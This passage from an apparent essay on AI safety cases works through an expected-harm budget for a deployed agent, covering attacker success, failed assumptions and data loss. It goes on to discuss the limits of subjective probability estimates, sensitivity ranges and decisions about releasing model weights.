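| Attackers | 100 attackers, 2% succeed, 1 customer each | 3 | 2 |
| Failed assumptions | 1% chance, 1,000 customers harmed before withdrawal | 5 | 10 |
| Total | | 10 | 13 |

(The total is very slightly too high, because the first two rows apply only when the assumptions hold.)

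Failed assumptions account for 77% of the expected harm, and they also made up most of the bound on conditional claims. Making the agent twice as reliable in ordinary use would prevent half an incident a year. If the developer noticed a failed assumption early enough to limit the harm to 100 customers, that would prevent nine incidents a year and reduce the total to four.

The expected number of incidents doesn't show how they are distributed. In 99 years out of 100, failed assumptions harm nobody, and in the remaining year a thousand customers lose their data at once. van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage. The developer should therefore also limit the size of the largest event, and shouldn't accept a greater risk of disaster in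 exchange for fewer small incidents.

### Whether such numbers are worth having

The 1% in the budget is a guess, and multiplying it by a thousand makes the answer look like a measurement. Barrett and colleagues declined to give point estimates in the main text of their review because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Calculation also couldn't settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. Feakins and colleagues likewise expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI.

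A developer can answer part of this objection by trying a range of guesses. If the chance of a failed assumption is anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the original total is anywhere from 4 to 53 incidents. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but the same calculation can be used to find the chance at which the decision changes. The total stays within ten if the chance is at most 0.7% with the slow response, or at most 7% with the fast one. People who cannot agree whether the chance is 0.5% or 1% might still agree that it is below 7%, and they could then approve the agent with the fast response without settling on an estimate.

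A safety case that calls all three parts "low" instead of giving numbers still depends on somebody's guess about how large their sum is, but readers can't check that guess.

However, a range of guesses does not account for a danger left out of the sum. Anthropic's February analysis left out traffic from the company's contractors, in effect treating its risk as zero. A dissent report might catch such an omission, since its author is looking for what the training team forgot, but nobody can show that the list of dangers is complete.

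The numbers are also less useful when the range is wide and the developer can't withdraw the model. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and its experts put the chance that somebody will eventually use them to kill a thousand people between 0.01% and 10%. The expected number of deaths is between 0.1 and 100. If the developer would accept at most one expected death, it needs evidence that the chance is no higher than 0.1%. Until then, it can keep the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw it.
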